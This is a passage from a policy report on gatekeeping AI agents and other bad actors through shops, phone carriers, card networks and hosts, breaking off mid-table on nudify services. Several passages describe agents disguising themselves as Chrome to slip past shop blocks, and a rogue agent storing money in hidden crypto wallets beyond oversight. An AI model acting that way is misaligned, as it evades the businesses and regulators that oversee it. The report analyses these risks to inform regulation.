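An agent with access to a customer's account can spend money and read the order history. If it buys the wrong thing or leaks a password, the customer will probably complain to Amazon, which did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it. Perplexity says Comet stores login details on the user's own machine, but Amazon cannot easily verify that. In November 2026 two users sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet kept sending the company the full addresses of pages they visited after they had turned off that sharing, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. No court has ruled on the allegation, but it illustrates why a shop might not want to rely on an agent company's assurances.

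Amazon also argues that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Its spokeswoman compared such agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. This is the strongest part of Amazon's case, since customers can be free to choose an agent without the agent posing as Chrome. Amazon also had to spend money on new systems to filter out traffic from hidden agents. And it says agents bypass its personalised pages, so shoppers see products that aren't selected using their history.

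### The case for the user's choice

Perplexity's best argument is that the Assistant does only what the customer may already do by hand. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. People don't generally think Apple needs the shop's permission for that. Amazon answered that the Assistant does much more than passively display pages as a browser does. The judges did not decide whether the comparison holds.

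Perplexity also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising. Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertisements in 2025, and, as Perplexity put it, agents "don't have eyeballs" to see them. Amazon also has its own agents to promote. In May 2026 it put an AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping, inside its search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Its Buy For Me tool lets users shop other brands within Amazon's app.

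Civil-liberties groups are more concerned about research than shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in court alongside the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that volunteers allow to access their accounts. If a platform could make this access legally count as hacking by sending a letter, it could shut down research into its own conduct.

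Both sides have a point about disclosure. As Amazon refuses more agents, more of them will hide what they are, which will give Amazon better reasons to refuse them.

### Certification as a right of access

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes to resolve this with a delegation right, which it defines as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The user can withdraw the right at any time. The agent acts as the user's representative, not as a new account owner, and may do only what the user could. The right covers only how someone uses an account, so it does not permit a company to scrape a site or defeat its security.

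They compare three regimes. Under Platform Control, the platform may refuse any agent. Under User Control, the account holder may bring any agent. Under Certified Delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets verifiable standards and may refuse any other. These standards include the user's explicit authorisation, auditable records, limits on request rates and minimal data collection. The platform cannot refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated.

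The model has three parties, who invest first and then bargain over the proceeds. In a simpler, invented example, a developer must spend $6 million to make its agent work well with one shop, and the result is worth $10 million. The agent could also cause $3 million of harm, of which the developer would bear only $0.5 million. A $1 million safeguard would prevent all of the harm.

| Regime | What the developer does | Developer's profit | Total gain |
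|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Control | Stays out, because the shop could threaten to block the agent and take half the $10 million | 0 | 0 |
| User Control | Builds the agent, keeps $8 million of the value and skips the safeguard | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Certified Delegation | Builds the agent, keeps $8 million of the value and pays for the safeguard to get access | $1 million | $3 million |

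Certification does best here because it makes the developer pay for safety and then protects that investment. But I chose the numbers to show the mechanism, and with other numbers, another regime would do better.

Zhang and Xu's simulations are also illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. Zhang and Xu conclude that User Control suits settings where users and agents create most of the value, and Platform Control suits settings where privacy, identity or harm to third parties matters more.

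### When safety keeps out a rival

The example also shows how a dominant platform could defeat the scheme. The certified developer makes only $1 million, so a further $1.1 million of tests and paperwork would keep it out even if no one refused it entry. Amazon could afford such costs for its own agents far more easily than a start-up. If Amazon wrote the standard or chose the certifier, Certified Delegation would in effect be Platform Control. An independent certifier avoids this problem but can be too lax, as TRUSTe was with its privacy certificates.

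Zhang and Xu recognise that a technical restriction can both protect safety and exclude competitors. Amazon's motives are probably mixed. A regulator could ask which of Amazon's objections would remain if an agent identified itself, protected passwords and limited its requests, without having to determine those motives. The main remaining objection would be that agents bypass Amazon's advertisements and personalised pages. That is a commercial loss, but none of the standards Zhang and Xu list would require an agent to look at advertisements. Amazon might reasonably charge agents a fee instead, though a high enough fee would amount to a refusal. A regulator could also require Amazon's own shopping agents to pass the same tests.

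A right of access would complement Hadfield's duty to verify registration by requiring businesses to admit agents that qualify. Honest developers would then gain something by identifying their agents, whereas identifying an agent to Amazon today mostly risks getting it blocked. The right would do little about an agent that could not pass certification. Its maker could still disguise it as Chrome on a customer's computer, and if it worked like Comet, hacking law would probably not apply to the maker.

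## Phone companies removed from the US telephone network

All American phone companies must refuse calls from a carrier that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has removed from its register, which opened in 2021. By contrast, Amazon chose to refuse Perplexity's agent, and other shops were free to let it in. The phone rule is a working version of the duty to verify that Hadfield proposes for AI.

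Phone companies are removed from the US telephone network to stop illegal robocalls. A robocall is made with an automatic dialler or with a recorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls are lawful, such as a clinic's appointment reminder, and many phone frauds involve no robocall because a person does the talking. Figures on robocalls are therefore only a rough guide to illegal calls.

### A register that carriers must check

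The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a proposal from July, also explains the current rules. Every company that carries calls on the US network, including resellers, must file its business details in the database, certify how far it has adopted call signing, and submit a plan for preventing illegal robocalls. Other carriers may accept calls directly from a company only if the database lists it. Calls to 911 are exempt, so a removed company's customers can still reach emergency services.

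A call often passes through several carriers, and each has to check only the one that hands it the call. If one carrier ignores the rule, a removed company's calls can reach everyone further along. In April 2026 the FCC proposed to fine Voxbeam for carrying calls from a foreign company that was not listed in the database. The FCC has also proposed to specify how often carriers must check the database, which would bring the system closer to the continual checks Hadfield wants for AI models.

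The register is manageable because it lists phone companies rather than individual callers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from May, counted 10,872 companies on it in April 2026, compared with 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024.

### How carriers sign calls

Fraudsters often make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, which is called spoofing. US carriers counter spoofing with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards that resembles the signed web requests some AI agents use.

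1. The originating carrier, which puts the call onto the network, decides how much it knows. It may state level A if it can identify its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Level B means that it can identify the customer but has not verified the right to the number. Level C means that it has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B.
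2. The carrier puts its own name, the calling number and the level into a small data package, signs the package with its private key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. It also attaches the location of the matching public key.
3. Any carriers in between pass the package along.
4. The receiving carrier fetches the public key, verifies the signature, and can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

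To sign calls, a carrier needs a token from a private administrator and then a certificate from one of 11 approved companies. Certificates expire, so the carrier has to present its token again from time to time.

A valid signature shows which carrier signed the call and that nobody has altered the signed details since. It does not show that the stated attestation level is true, because the carrier chooses the level itself. It also does not show that the call is lawful, because a fraudster calling from a number he has legitimately rented can correctly receive an A-level attestation.

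In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 spoofed calls with an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

### Companies removed since 2025

The FCC removed over 1,400 filings between January 2025 and July 2026. Some removals concerned tracebacks, in which an industry group follows a suspicious call from carrier to carrier until it finds the source. The table lists the main removals, including a later round in September.

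| Date | Companies removed | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | 185 | Failed to submit updated plans and certifications due in February 2024 |
| 25 August 2025 | 1,203 | Filings lacked required information |
| Later in 2025 | 12 | Did not respond to traceback requests |
| 12 March 2026 | Belthrough | Ignored a notice about suspected illegal traffic |
| 12 June 2026 | SK Teleco | Responded inadequately to 16 tracebacks, then ignored an order about them |
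| 2 September 2026 | 14 | Did not correct deficient filings when ordered |

The FCC carried out the mass removal after a long series of warnings. Roth Jackson's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the FCC had given 2,411 companies until the end of December 2024 to correct their filings. According to TLP's *FCC’s Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025), the first group had missed a deadline of 26 February 2024, so the FCC took more than 17 months to remove them. Other carriers then had two business days to stop accepting their calls. When the FCC (2025) removed the second group, it described this as "effectively disconnecting them" from the phone network.

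Of the 1,416 companies in the table, 1,402 lost their listing because of deficient paperwork, including the 14 that the FCC (2026) removed in September. Requiring accurate paperwork is reasonable, since a register full of abandoned entries is of little use. But missing a filing deadline doesn't mean a company has carried illegal calls, and one that works with fraudsters can still file on time.

Illegal calls seem to be concentrated among far fewer companies than bad paperwork is. ZipDX, a telecoms company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined. If that holds more widely, removing the right 25 companies could stop far more illegal calls than removing 1,400 others.

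The FCC can use the same paperwork to remove a company for misconduct. Belthrough had certified, under penalty of perjury, that it would help the FCC investigate illegal robocalls, but it then ignored the FCC. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) explains that this contradicted the certification. The FCC could therefore remove Belthrough for a false filing.

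### Whether unwanted calls declined

The FCC says its removals have been "effective at removing bad actor and non-compliant providers' filings". That assessment counts bans and doesn't measure whether people received fewer illegal calls.

Most figures on robocalls come from companies that sell protection against them, and the figures don't all measure the same thing. TNS (2023), which sells call analysis to carriers, estimated that Americans received 70 billion unwanted robocalls in 2022, slightly fewer than before. "Unwanted" is broader than "illegal", since a lawful sales call can be unwanted. The estimate predates the mass removal by more than two years.

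TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that robocalls made up 3.2% of the calls that users of the company's software received from other carriers in August, down from 3.5% in July. TransNexus does not separate lawful robocalls from illegal ones, and its customers may not be typical. Its percentages can't be combined with TNS's estimate into a single trend.

There was no obvious improvement right after the mass removal. Three months later, TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) reported a sharp rise in robocalls among calls signed at level B. That does not prove the removals failed, because the rise might have been larger without them. Consumer complaints would not settle the question either, because their number depends on how many people report calls, and some are about lawful calls.

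The best test would be for the FCC to count how often each company appeared in tracebacks before its removal, then check whether the same callers used other carriers afterwards. This would measure displacement as well as the direct effect of removal.

Some older evidence suggests that robocallers avoid well-protected carriers. In TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023), the seven largest carriers' share of unwanted robocalls fell from 8% in the first half of 2022 to 2% a year later, which TNS attributes to call signing. But the decline could mean either that the robocallers stopped calling or that they moved to smaller carriers.

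### Fraudulent calls with valid signatures

Industry filings quoted by the FCC suggest that many illegal calls are signed at level A or B. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, reported in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls carried level A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies, and found that more than half carried level A or B. Both organizations have an interest in stricter rules, and the association's sample covers only one kind of fraud.

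TNS's figures on invalid numbers are stronger evidence, because a carrier can hardly have verified a customer's right to an invalid number. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave it to 57%.

The levels still give some indication of which calls are robocalls. In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls at level A, 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. A carrier could use these differences as one clue among several, but it could not safely block everything at level C. TransNexus' figures imply that doing so would stop about 45% of the robocalls that carry any of the three levels. It would also block about 12 other calls for every robocall, and some of the robocalls would be lawful.

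Convo, which provides sign-language relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may get level C and that carriers might then block them or mark them as spam.

An earlier FCC report to Congress, cited in FCC (2024), found that call signing works as designed but that its benefits depend on carriers applying it properly. Some carriers have a financial reason not to, because they earn more when they carry more calls. Anthropic has the same conflict of interest, since it earns revenue from accounts it may later ban.

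The private body that governs call signing has rarely revoked the tokens that carriers need to sign calls. It told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked one on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has revoked tokens after FCC enforcement actions, and says that other carriers corrected their signing after complaints. The FCC thinks the body may be "too forgiving". As far as the FCC knows, the body has also never suspended or removed any of the companies that issue signing certificates.

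### Unchecked filings and new names

Some companies got into the database even though a quick reading would have shown that their filings were deficient. One submitted an unrelated tax document instead of a plan to prevent robocalls. Another, Chase Tech, used the personal details of someone unconnected to the company. FCC staff often find plans that contain very little information, and they suspect that some companies deliberately submit files that the FCC's software cannot read.

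A removed company may not file again without the consent of two FCC bureaus, but its owners can try to return under another name. The FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies it had ordered to stop carrying illegal traffic. The three shared staff, network addresses and customers. The FCC also suspects that some people create dummy filings in advance, so a removed company can quickly resume business under a name already listed.

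New filings soon outnumbered the ones removed. TransNexus calculated in *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) that the two August removals took out about 13.7% of all filings, which implies that the database shrank from roughly 10,100 filings to 8,700. By April 2026 it had 10,872, a gain of more than 2,000 in about eight months. Many of these were probably legitimate. In February the FCC reminded mobile resellers that they must file, and in March it provisionally readmitted 35 removed companies while they corrected their filings. But the total doesn't show how many of the other filings came from old companies using new names.

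### Older networks and foreign calls

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. If a call passes through an older segment, the signature can get lost, and the receiving carrier cannot tell whether the call ever had one. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations, told the FCC that these older segments are what most undermines call signing. Both associations want carriers to connect with one another over internet technology, so they have a stake in the argument, but TransNexus' data partly support their claim. Only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, the highest share TransNexus had recorded.

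Carriers signed 85% of the calls between the largest companies in 2025 but only 17.5% of those between smaller ones, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* (2026), which summarises a TNS report. A carrier that refused all unsigned calls would therefore cut off many ordinary customers of small phone companies. Websites face much the same problem with visitors that do not sign their requests.

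Calls from abroad are harder to control because the FCC has little direct power over foreign carriers. It relies on American carriers to refuse calls from foreign companies that are not in the database, much as Hadfield expects business customers to make foreign AI developers register. Some foreign companies do register as a result. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom all had subsidiaries in the database, and in December 2025 the FCC, citing national security concerns, ordered them to explain why they should stay in it.

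The duty to refuse unlisted foreign carriers covers only calls that display a US number. The FCC chose this limit because foreign robocalls succeed mostly when people think the caller is American. It now worries that fraudsters will switch to foreign numbers and has proposed extending the duty to all calls.

### Penalties, fees and faster removal

The FCC has tightened some rules. A company that submits false information faces a base penalty of $10,000, and one that fails to update its filing within 10 business days faces $1,000. The FCC treats each violation as continuing until the company corrects it. Companies must also confirm by 1 March each year that their filings are accurate. The FCC has adopted a $100 fee for new filings and annual renewals, but the fee had not taken effect as of July 2026.

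These sums may not deter a company that exists only on paper. As with banned AI accounts, deterrence depends largely on what a new identity costs. A $100 fee adds almost nothing to that cost, and a company with no assets can ignore a $10,000 penalty. The FCC has therefore asked whether companies should have to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay. The bank would examine the applicant first, and a removed company would need a new letter to return under another name. The FCC is considering an exemption for companies that have operated for three years, but honest start-ups would have to pay for the letter.

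Faster removal would reduce what an operator earns from each identity. For serious filing violations, the FCC now gives a company 10 days to respond before ordering its removal, and has proposed shortening this to five. Its separate procedure against suspected illegal traffic is slower. A company has at least 14 days to investigate after the first notice and at least 14 more to answer an initial order, and other carriers do not have to begin blocking until 30 days after the final order. This takes at least 58 days, during which a carrier can transmit a very large number of calls.

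The FCC has also proposed holding back suspicious filings before they appear in the database and requiring carriers to refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. It is asking whether to bar the people behind removed companies and whether to require audits. As of July 2026, it had not adopted any of these measures.

### What carries over to AI

The phone system shows that a government can make thousands of competing companies refuse the same actor within days. Voluntary refusal probably wouldn't be enough, since some carriers kept accepting SK Teleco's calls after repeated tracebacks had connected it with scams. A government could enforce a register of AI models or agents in the same way, but it would also need a way to recognise a removed company under a new name and staff with time to read the filings.

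The comparison fails where an AI system does not need the businesses that check the register. A phone fraudster must get calls to Americans onto the US network, and the last carrier is always within the FCC's reach. Someone can run an AI model privately without going through any comparable network. The caller who used the imitation of Biden's voice needed Lingo or another carrier to deliver it, but could have made the recording with a copy of a voice model on a private computer.

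## Payment networks as a point of exclusion

A fraudster blocked from the phone network can switch to email, but anyone who sells to the public still has to collect payment. Most online shoppers in Western countries pay by card, and only Visa and Mastercard reach nearly all of them. Researchers have also measured exclusion better in payment networks than almost anywhere else, because they could buy from the offenders and see which bank took the payment.

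### Tracing spam to its banks

By 2010, most spammers had switched to advertising on commission for "affiliate programmes", businesses that ran the online shops, arranged delivery and took payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated which services behind this trade would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and visited sites that accounted for 98% of them. They then matched the shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software to 45 affiliate programmes and ordered goods from the main ones.

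A card payment involves two banks. One issues the customer's card, and the other, the acquiring bank, accepts the payment for the seller and answers to the card network for what the seller does. The researchers tried to make 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 76 were authorised, and only 13 acquiring banks handled them. Three banks served programmes that accounted for more than 95% of the spam, and a single bank in Azerbaijan served programmes that accounted for over 60%. These percentages measure spam rather than sales, so they don't show how much revenue would stop if the three banks refused to handle the payments.

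Other parts of the business were also concentrated but much easier to replace. One registrar, for example, had sold nearly 40% of the web addresses, but there were about 900 other registrars and a new address could cost under $1. By contrast, opening a new merchant account directly with a bank took days or weeks. Intermediaries were quicker, but the researchers found none that could open an account in less than five days.

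Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many programmes used the same bank throughout, most of those that moved went to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. Evidently, few banks were willing to take this business, but the follow-up couldn't show what sellers would do if somebody systematically closed their accounts.

### What happened when brand owners complained

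In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules and raised the fines for acquiring banks that served sellers of counterfeits. Brand owners began to buy suspect goods and send the evidence to the card networks, which identified the acquiring bank and told it to act. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes over two years, including the earlier purchases. Of the 676 orders they attempted, 429 succeeded, with payments going through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 of the brand owners' complaints.

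The researchers then recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from programmes whose merchant accounts had fallen out of use.

| Accounts that fell out of use | Number | Next payment at the same bank | Next payment at a different bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Pharmacies, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
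| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to other banks, but pharmacies were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, though the 38% represents only six accounts. The figures are for accounts, not businesses, so one persistent programme can appear several times. A failed purchase also doesn't always mean the seller had lost its bank, because some shops had learned to recognise the researchers.

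For software, the sellers' own messages are better evidence. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products and about each new account those programmes opened. One programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon announced that all the software programmes had closed. In fact, at least two survived by dropping the company's products, but McCoy and colleagues describe the trade as decimated.

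Pharmacies came under less consistent pressure and had more money to resist it. One modest-sized programme, PharmCash, had two accounts when the complaints began. It lost both within two months, opened two more, lost those after further complaints, and then opened two at Chinese banks. In nearly all other cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. According to the study, sellers needed weeks to find a new bank, but it doesn't measure how long they went without one.

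### Why the gate held as well as it did

Sellers had few alternatives. Every acquiring bank had to follow the card networks' rules, so a seller who changed banks was still bound by the same rules. Only a minority of banks would knowingly take high-risk customers, and those banks had a lot to lose if Visa fined or expelled them.

Brand owners were also willing to police access to the payment network, since they wanted the counterfeits gone and a test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. An acquiring bank has less reason to look closely because it earns fees from a fraudulent seller. But only the brand owner could say that a sale was unauthorised, so several pharmacies replaced branded drugs with generic equivalents. A victim with no brand to protect and no contact with Visa would have no comparable way to complain.

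A merchant account is also a much more expensive identity than the others discussed so far. In the earlier example, an AI account costs $5 no matter how much its owner uses it. For high-risk sellers, banks commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a seller can lose all of it when an account closes. Some sellers have lost more than $1 million this way.

Suppose a pharmacy sells $20,000 of pills a day at a profit of 15%, or $3,000, and that replacing an account costs it $24,000 in fees and lost time. Without a holdback, it recovers this cost in 8 days. If it also forfeits $2,000 a day of held-back revenue, it keeps only $1,000 a day and needs 24 days. A seller whose profit is below 10% loses money on any account that closes before the bank has started to release the holdback. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the seller has only one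 account and forfeits the whole holdback.)

A programme could open accounts at several banks in advance and keep selling when one account was closed. 33Drugs, for example, took payments through four banks at once. Having spare accounts avoids most of the lost time but not the lost holdback, and each one costs money to maintain.

Sellers also tried to keep investigators out, though this lost them some sales. At least 14 pharmacy programmes phoned customers to confirm orders, and some asked for identity papers. An advertiser for one of these programmes complained that only about 10% of his orders were now completed. Other programmes disguised what they sold, and the share of pharmacy payments with a false business category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Banks closed such accounts as soon as they noticed the false category, without needing a complaint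 from a brand owner.

In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) similarly found that undermining the payment system of services that overload websites for a fee could limit what the sellers were able to do. Across all this work, however, the strong claim for exclusion holds at most for some software sellers. The weak claim is well supported, since closing accounts took time and money from nearly everyone affected. Neither spam study measured how many fewer counterfeit drugs people bought as a result.

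### Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures with them, using an on-site currency called Buzz. Many of the models make sexual images, and some reproduced the likenesses of real people without their consent. Civitai's case differs from the spam cases because it was an established company with well-known investors, and much of what the payment companies objected to was legal.

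According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. The processors' side isn't public. Civitai made concessions but did not remove all adult content. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, and stopped creators earning money from the likenesses of real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

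Civitai still lost its card processor, which withdrew on 22 May, a day earlier than the company had expected. Civitai explained in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that some payment companies consider AI image sites high-risk, especially if users can post mature content. It refused to reverse the April bans because specialist processors would not talk to it without them. It then banned models of real people altogether, citing payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

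Payment companies thus got Civitai to remove models designed to imitate real people, which years of criticism apparently had not done. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that about 15% were designed for this purpose. Civitai eventually deleted at least 50,000 such models. The pressure also reached at least one rival, Tensor.Art, which "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported. A site that depends on the same card networks can't easily profit by hosting content that another has removed.

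Users moved much of the material to places where nobody had to pay. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that a group organised on Discord had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names that hid their purpose. That is about a tenth of the number deleted, not counting private copies or copies on other sites. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) also reports a mass move of models to CivArchive, a site that lists models hosted elsewhere, on 24 April 2025, a day after Civitai tightened its rules and a month before it lost card payments. The new rules are therefore the more likely cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

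Civitai kept operating. Before the cut-off, it urged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz. It then turned to gift cards, cryptocurrency and other substitutes. The number of users buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Losing card payments probably caused much of the fall, but the content bans must have driven away some customers, and others may still have been using Buzz they had bought in bulk in May.

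In October Civitai turned Civitai Green, until then a filtered view of its main site, into a separate service that excludes adult content and takes cards through the processor Stripe. The main site kept its adult content but did not accept cards. Civitai also restricted its free currency to non-sexual images, so users had to earn or buy another kind to make sexual ones. It announced that it would stop asking payment companies for permission and that it wanted to build software that would let anyone run a similar site.

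The threat of exclusion therefore changed Civitai's rules more than the exclusion itself did. The company had a reason to compromise while it still hoped to keep its processor or find another, but less reason once it had learned to operate without card payments on the main site. By the end of May 2026, Wang and colleagues counted 10,678 models on Civitai they classed as made for harmful services, the most on any of the eight sites they studied. Their definition covers anything that at least one major site restricts, so it includes a great deal of legal pornography.

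Wang and colleagues found that some developers of these models use the models' descriptions to send customers to outside shops, which sell premium versions or custom training. One network had completed 914 paid commissions. A payment processor that cuts off the hosting site does not cut off these shops, though the study doesn't show whether Civitai's loss of card payments encouraged developers to use them.

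### How a card network can recognise an agent

AI agents mostly use the card networks to make payments, whereas spammers and Civitai needed them to receive payments. The networks want to admit agents acting for legitimate customers without admitting thieves. Three schemes launched in 2025 divide the work of vouching for an agent differently.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops identify agents whose operators Visa has approved. The agent signs its requests to shops, much as a signed web crawler does, and a shop can turn away an agent whose signature doesn't match a key that Visa recognises. Mastercard's Agent Pay builds the check into the payment. A registered agent receives a token that replaces the card number and works only for that agent, within limits the cardholder has approved. A payment outside those limits can be declined.

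In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy or approves a particular basket of goods. The shop and the payment company can then check that the purchase matches the mandate. A match gives them evidence if the customer later denies having ordered the goods, but it does little to show whether the agent is safe in other respects.

All three make it easier to accept an honest agent, but none stops a dishonest one from typing an ordinary card number into a checkout page, as a person would. Shops can't refuse every purchase that lacks an agent's credentials, just as websites can't refuse every unsigned visitor. The networks could require credentials only from agents they had already recognised by other means.

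In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues said the wider effort to build infrastructure for agents was still at an early stage. The card networks don't seem to have published how many agents or purchases these schemes have refused, so there are no figures yet to compare with the spam studies. Hadfield and colleagues also point out that agent payment protocols mostly standardise how agents carry out transactions. The protocols do little to stop an agent from accumulating money, because each payment can be authorised while the total keeps growing.

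In the spam cases, acquiring banks closed accounts because Visa could fine them for their customers' conduct. Card networks could strengthen the schemes by making the companies that vouch for agents liable in the same way. Those companies would then have a reason to vet agents carefully and withdraw approval quickly. They would probably also refuse small developers whose agents they couldn't afford to investigate, just as banks refuse entire categories of high-risk shops.

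### Cryptocurrency as the way out

An agent refused by card networks could use cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues warn that if rules on agents' access to ordinary payments are too strict, a rogue agent may earn money in the informal economy and store it in hidden crypto wallets. They consider this route particularly dangerous because cryptocurrencies have no significant barrier to entry, no built-in identity check, no way to reverse a payment and little oversight.

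A bank investigates a high-risk seller and holds back part of its revenue because the bank must pay if customers successfully dispute their payments. Cryptocurrency payments cannot be reversed, so no acquiring bank carries that risk and no one has a reason to demand a deposit. A new wallet costs almost nothing and can be used at once, so closing one deters nobody unless the money in it can be frozen too.

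Businesses that sell to the public still lose many buyers when they can't take cards, because human customers have so far been reluctant to pay in cryptocurrency. Some of the counterfeit software sellers tried Bitcoin and PayPal after losing their banks, and McCoy and colleagues report that by all accounts this failed. Bitcoin was only three years old then, but Civitai had similar trouble 13 years later, even though its customers were presumably comfortable with new technology.

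This evidence is less reassuring about AI agents. Civitai's customers had to set up a wallet and buy cryptocurrency, and many apparently didn't bother, but that inconvenience is not an obstacle for software. Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to keep each token worth one dollar, also remove the risk that the money will lose half its value in a month. The payment standard x402, which the crypto company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a program pay for a web service in stablecoins without opening an account. The service replies to a request with its price, and the program sends the request again with a signed payment attached.

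Cryptocurrency users still depend on companies that can block them, though on fewer of them. An AI agent renting computers with cryptocurrency must find a provider that accepts its tokens or an exchange that will convert them to dollars, and regulated exchanges check their customers' identities. The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can also freeze tokens in a particular wallet. Such measures had some effect on the Russian exchange Garantex, but a limited one. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, but it kept operating until March 2025, when police in several countries seized its servers and the stablecoin issuer Tether froze some of its funds. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned another exchange, Grinex, which it said Garantex's employees had created to replace it.

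Hadfield and colleagues discuss requiring agents to pass compliance checks before they make transactions, barring them from some kinds of transaction, and giving banks procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. These measures all apply to regulated finance, so they might also drive agents out of it. Extending know-your-customer checks across the whole economy would leave agents fewer ways to avoid scrutiny, but Hadfield and colleagues think it would be onerous and hard to do uniformly.

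They prefer to begin with the models. AI companies could train their agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly told them to use it. This takes little effort and adds no new checks for human users of cryptocurrency. It could prevent an ordinary commercial agent from drifting into unregulated finance during another task. But it is much weaker against the agents that the warning is about. A criminal can give the instruction, and someone who runs an open-weight model can train the refusal out of it. If an agent has already gone beyond what anyone authorised, its training has failed in at least one respect, so relying on its training about cryptocurrency would be risky.

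## Nudify services and a forum dropped by their providers

Nudify services are websites, apps and chat bots that use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or pornographic image. The customer uploads a picture, usually of a woman, and may pay as little as $1. These services have to attract the public, so they need search engines, advertising, app stores and easy sign-in as well as hosting and payment. Campaigners and regulators have pressed the companies that provide these to refuse nudify services, with mixed results.

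### What the services depend on

Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 nudify websites in July 2025 for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and visitors could sign in to 53 with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found a similar concentration among 181 sites in March 2026. Cloudflare served 104 of them and the hosting company Vercel served 28, though the institute saw no sign that either company knew it was serving nudify sites.

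*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, a 2025 academic paper, put the number of nudify services at more than 200 and listed Google's search results, Visa and Mastercard among the services that support them.

A supplier that serves many sites may still be easy to replace, as the spam studies found with web-address registrars. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes that the standard software behind most of these sites lets operators move quickly to another host. Many operators also run several sites, so closing one domain may do little harm to its owner. In a close examination of 28 of the busier sites, the institute found at least 12 groups of domains that apparently shared an operator.

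Card networks have less leverage here than they had over spammers. Many sites display card companies' logos, but the institute found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a payment company to recognise the seller. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, so both companies help collect money for services they ban from those stores.

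The institute also estimated how visitors reached the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Route | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
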